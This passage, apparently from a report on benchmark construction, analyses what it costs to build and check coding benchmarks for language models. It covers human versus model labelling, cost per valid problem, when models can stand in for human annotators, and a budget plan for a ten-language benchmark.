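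The 236 ties are less informative. Reviewers were instructed on the form to choose "Tie" if both descriptions were good, so a tie does not mean that the two were equally good, and the form had no option for two bad ones. Reviewers could also see the code, which makes it easy to miss a detail that the description leaves out. Nobody tried to solve the problems from the two sets of descriptions.

Li and colleagues examined 50 of GPT-4's failed answers and attributed 29 to faulty logic, 20 to missing information about the surrounding project, and only one to a vague description. This is encouraging, but GPT-4 had written the descriptions itself.

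The comparison covers only the labelling. Working developers had already written the code and the tests, and the pipeline kept only functions whose tests ran. The five minutes therefore covers only describing a finished function, whereas the five hours for ClassEval covers creating a complete problem.

The cost comparison also depends on the wage. Li and colleagues paid $7.50 an hour, just above the US federal minimum. At $60 an hour, the same 23 hours would have cost $1,380, and GPT-4 would have been about 440 times cheaper instead of 55 times.

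### ConvCodeWorld: a saving against people nobody hired

*CONVCODEWORLD* (Han, Hwang et al., 2025) tests how well models correct their code over up to ten rounds of feedback. GPT-4o played the user and commented on each attempt. The model that needed the most help, CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, received 15,905 comments, which cost $215. Han and colleagues estimate that people would have charged $14,792, so GPT-4o cost about 1.5% as much.

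They did not pay anyone to write comments. They assumed 96 seconds per comment, a figure from an earlier benchmark, and $35.04 an hour, the average for all US private-sector employees outside farming. These inputs give

15,905 × 96 / 3,600 × $35.04 = $14,862,

or $70 more than the printed figure, probably because of rounding. The choice of wage makes a much bigger difference. At EvoCodeBench's $7.50 an hour the comments would cost about $3,200, and at $60 an hour about $25,400. GPT-4o's share of the human price is then anywhere from 0.8% to 6.8%.

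The $215 is also a running cost, because every new model writes different code and needs new comments. To avoid paying this each time, Han and colleagues recorded one weak model's conversations and had other models continue from them. The resulting rankings correlated closely with those from live feedback (0.82 to 0.99).

### The cost of a valid problem

Prices are easier to compare when they refer to problems that are fit to use:

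cost per valid problem = (production + checking) / share valid.

The cost per valid candidate is the cost of producing and checking one candidate, divided by the fraction of candidates that are valid. Suppose a model generates a candidate for $0.10, a programmer earning $30 an hour spends ten minutes checking it, and 87.6% of candidates are valid, as AutoCodeBench's annotators found. Each valid candidate then costs ($0.10 + $5.00) / 0.876 = $5.82, close to McEval's $6.

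| Change to the example | Cost per valid problem |
|---|---|
| None | $5.82 |
| Generation costs $1.00 | $6.85 |
| Only half of the candidates are valid | $10.20 |
| Checking takes 20 minutes | $11.53 |
| Checkers earn $60 an hour | $11.53 |
| Checkers earn $7.50 an hour | $1.54 |
| Nobody checks | $0.11 |

Raising the price of generation tenfold adds about a dollar to the total, while doubling the checking time or the wage nearly doubles it. The last row looks cheap, but the builder still has the 12.4% of problems that are faulty and doesn't know which they are.

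The formula assumes that the checker finds every fault. If the checker catches 80% of the faulty problems and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones, 1,000 candidates yield 832 sound problems and 25 faulty ones. The cost per valid problem rises to $6.13, and 2.9% of the finished set is faulty.

*EnactToM* (2026), a non-coding benchmark that tests whether agents can reason about what others know, cost $0.74 per generated task but $9.70 per accepted task, because the automatic filters kept only about one in 13.

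The same applies to people. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people and models interpret the word "they", paid crowdworkers $40.98 per 100 examples. It could use the answers of fewer than half of the crowdworkers, so 100 usable examples cost $93.33. Local students were cheaper, at $68.75.

Verification can be a large part of the cost even when a model does it. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro designed the tasks for $263 and Claude Opus 4.6 verified them for $252. The pipeline kept 1,854 tasks and dropped 151, so a finished task cost about 28 cents on average, almost half of it for verification.

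Comparisons of hours need the same care as comparisons of dollars, because an hour of a maintainer's time is not equivalent to an hour of a program's running time. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) describes CropChat, a set of 242 coding tasks made from 338 candidates. It reports 1.77 "active worker hours" per finished task and compares this with the more than 40 hours that maintainers spent on each FrontierCode task. CropChat's 428 worker hours took 44 hours of clock time, so the workers appear to be automated processes running in parallel.

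A saving in hours can also shrink when converted into money. AutoBaxBuilder's twelvefold saving in hours leaves out the $3.90 of model time that each scenario used. At $30 an hour, the three hours of writing cost $90, while the checking and the model together cost $11.40, so the saving is about eightfold. At $7.50 an hour, it is about fourfold.

Using volunteers can hide part of the cost. The budget for *Event-Centric Human Value Understanding in News-Domain Texts* (2026) was about $3,200 for models and $2,500 for paid reviewers, who checked only the cases that the automatic stages had not settled. The paid reviewers and volunteers worked 455 hours in total. At $30 an hour, their time would have cost $13,650, more than four times the model bill.

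### Which judgements a model can take over

Human time is the main expense, so it is useful to know which judgements can be made without it. In *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?*, Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues (2024) took ten labelling tasks from earlier studies that had published each person's ratings, and gave six models the same instructions and a few worked examples. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

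The table shows the average agreement for the three strongest models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4. The last column gives the share of items on which GPT-4 could replace one human rater without a statistically significant change in agreement.

| Judgement | Person and person | Person and model | Model and model | Replaceable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this summary of the code accurate? | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 100% |
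| Does it include everything important? | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 100% |
| Does it include only what is necessary? | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 100% |
| Are two summaries similar? | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 50% |
| Does a variable's name suit its value? | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 100% |
| Does a requirement state a cause and an effect? | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 60% |
| Do two functions have the same goal? | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 100% |
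| Do they perform the same operations? | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 100% |
| Do they have the same effects? | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 100% |
| Does a code change fix a warning? | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 50% |

The models tended to agree with people on the same tasks where they agreed with one another (correlation 0.65). A builder can measure agreement between models without hiring anyone, so Ahmed and colleagues suggest having several strong models label everything first. If their alpha is above 0.5, a model may replace one human rating on every item. If not, it may do so only on the items where it is most confident.

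They measured GPT-4's confidence by the probability it assigned to its own answer. To test this measure, they replaced one human rating with GPT-4's on the 10% of items where it was most confident, then on 20%, and so on, until agreement fell significantly. Choosing items by confidence generally worked better than choosing them at random.

Replacing one human rater with a model saves a modest share of the work, 33% with three raters per item and 9% with 11. Ahmed and colleagues advise against replacing all the human raters, because models agree with one another so well that a panel of them would look more reliable than it is.

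The 0.5 threshold also fits the evidence only loosely. Two models judging whether summaries are similar reach an agreement of 0.68, yet GPT-4 could replace a rater on only half the items. On whether a summary includes only what is necessary, GPT-4 passed the test because the people hardly agreed among themselves. The variable-name task had only 40 items, and with so little data a real change could easily fail to show up as significant.

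The last row is the most relevant to someone auditing a benchmark, because reading a code change and deciding whether it fixes a problem resembles an auditor's job. People agreed well on this judgement, but models did worst on it. Today's models are far stronger. The judges that Aggarwal and Hu tested this year caught 89% of known faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and that figure is useful because they measured it on auditing itself.

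### What later studies found

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) rejects the 0.5 threshold as too low and suggests 0.8, the usual standard for reliable human labels. Only one of the ten tasks, judging whether two functions have the same goal, would reach 0.8. The guidelines also treat agreement between models as necessary but not sufficient, because models can share a bias, and recommend having human experts check a sample.

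*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that this happens more with more accurate models. As models improve, agreement among them may therefore become a weaker sign that an answer is right.

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tested using agreement to pick individual cases. Three models read 618 recorded code changes and labelled each by purpose, such as fixing a defect or adding a feature.

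| How the models voted | Changes | Majority label matches the human label |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 521 | 86.0% |
| Two against one | 94 | 54.3% |
| All three differ | 3 | no majority |

Disagreement between models is a good signal of which items people should check. A person who reads a disputed item will find a mismatch with the models nearly half the time, compared with 14% for unanimous items. But there are many more unanimous items, so they contain about 73 of the 119 mismatches, and sending only disputed items to people would miss those three fifths. Some mismatches will be the human's mistake, because two people labelling the same changes agreed only moderately well (kappa 0.68), about as well as the models agreed with people.

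In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), a study of how people and models assign themes to text, unanimity among models was a less reliable guide to human judgment. When all five models assigned a theme, human coders also did so in 63% of cases, and 32% of the themes that people assigned were not assigned by any model. The paper also reports that confidence is a usable filter for only some models. GPT-4o, for instance, never reported a confidence above 0.9, so a fixed cut-off at that level would send all of its answers to people.

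How closely models agree with people still depends heavily on the label. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026) sorted research papers into 22 types of problem. The model matched each of two human coders in 67% to 82% of cases, while the coders matched each other in 66%. In *Prompt Quality and Pull Request Outcomes* (2026), a model rated developers' prompts. Its weighted kappa with human ratings was 0.53 for how much context a prompt gave but only 0.32 for how the prompt dealt with verification.

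The alternative annotator test is a more formal way to decide when a model may stand in for human annotators. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) reports that it needs at least three human annotators. A benchmark in ten programming languages would need three people who know each language, so a small project could probably run the test only in its main languages.

### A plan for 1,000 problems in ten languages

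Suppose a team has $20,000 for one year, pays programmers $30 an hour, and wants 100 short problems in each of ten languages. The times below are assumptions, which the team could soon correct by running a trial with 50 problems.

Forty tasks in the plan appear in all ten languages, which gives 400 problems for testing whether a model is weaker in Rust than in Python, for example. The other 600 problems, 60 per language, are each specific to one language and can cover features that others lack.

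| Work | Who does it | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines and a sandbox for each language | Programmers | 60 | $1,800 |
| Write 40 shared tasks and solve them independently | Two people per task | 80 | $2,400 |
| Check 360 translated versions | A programmer in each language | 60 | $1,800 |
| Check 685 generated candidates | A programmer in each language | 114 | $3,425 |
| Settle 120 disputed candidates | A second programmer | 30 | $900 |
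| Audit 200 finished problems and 20 planted faulty ones | Two reviewers and a third for disagreements | 115 | $3,450 |
| Generate, translate and solve problems | Models, at $0.50 per candidate or translation | | $520 |
| **First edition** | | **459** | **$14,295** |
| Replace the 600 language-specific problems after six months | As above, with an audit of 60 | 174 | $5,570 |
| **Year's total** | | **633** | **$19,865** |

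People write the 40 shared specifications, because a fault in one affects ten languages. One person spends 90 minutes writing each task, and another spends 30 minutes solving it from the description alone. For the language-specific problems, a model writes the description from its solution. Models describe finished code well but tend to leave out names and formats that the tests require. The programmer who checks a candidate problem should therefore read the description first and note anything unclear before opening the solution and the tests.

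A model from one company writes the first solution, and a model from another writes a second, working only from the description. When the two solutions give different outputs, a programmer decides which output fits the description, or rewrites the description. The plan allows 15 minutes for each of 120 such cases, about one candidate in six. Each company's model should generate half of the candidates so that the team can test for self-bias.

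Two solutions that agree can still be wrong together, so part of the ten-minute check goes to working out one awkward case by hand.

A model proposes the test inputs, the sandbox records the outputs, and an ordinary script turns them into assertions, since that step needs no judgement. The tests must reject a program that does nothing, as in ProgramBench, and a few deliberately wrong solutions. These checks run automatically and cost almost nothing.

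**Translation.** The team converts the test values with fixed rules and uses a model to adapt the wording and write a solution in the new language. A programmer who knows that language then spends ten minutes checking what automatic conversion tends to get wrong, such as integer division, rounding, types and reserved words. If one language can't express a task, the team drops it from all ten, because the comparison depends on having the same 40 tasks in each. The team should write a few spare tasks to replace any it drops.

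A model assigns the subject labels without human help. In EvoCodeBench, GPT-4 and the developers did this about equally well, and a wrong label does not change whether an answer passes. The team can base difficulty labels on measured pass rates.

Two reviewers who have not worked on the problems audit a random 20 per language, mixed with the planted faults. If they find ten faulty problems in the 200 sampled, the 95% interval for the fault rate of the whole set is 2.7% to 9%. A model could later replace one reviewer and save about $1,650, but only if it first matches human reviewers on a shared sample. That model should not come from either company whose models generated the problems.

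Human labor makes up 96% of the first edition's cost. The edition would cost about $28,000 if workers were paid $60 an hour, and about $4,000 at $7.50 an hour. Lower model prices would hardly change either total.

If money runs short, the team should reduce the number of problems before it reduces checking. Halving the number of language-specific problems saves about $2,330 and widens the margin of error in each language from about 10 points to 11.5. Skipping the check on generated candidates saves $3,425 but would leave about one in eight of them faulty, if they have the same fault rate as AutoCodeBench's.

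### Paying again when problems leak

Published problems end up in training data, so the cost of a benchmark depends on how long it stays usable. Li and colleagues planned to rebuild EvoCodeBench about every six months from projects created in the previous six months. The first version used projects from October 2023 to March 2024, after most of the tested models' training data ended. Li and colleagues warn that scores from different versions are not comparable, so each new version also requires running every model again.

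Replacing all 1,000 problems in the plan would cost about $12,500 each time, the plan's full cost apart from set-up. The budget covers replacing only the 600 language-specific problems. Keeping the 400 shared problems links the two editions and helps detect leaks. If a new model does much better on the old problems than on the new ones, and older models show no such gap, the new model has probably seen the old problems.

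The shared problems cost more to make, at about $11 each compared with $7.80 for the others, not counting set-up and audit. But if the shared problems stay useful for two years and the others for six months, the shared ones cost about $5.50 per year of use and the others $15.60. To last two years, the shared problems would have to stay unpublished, so outsiders could not check them.
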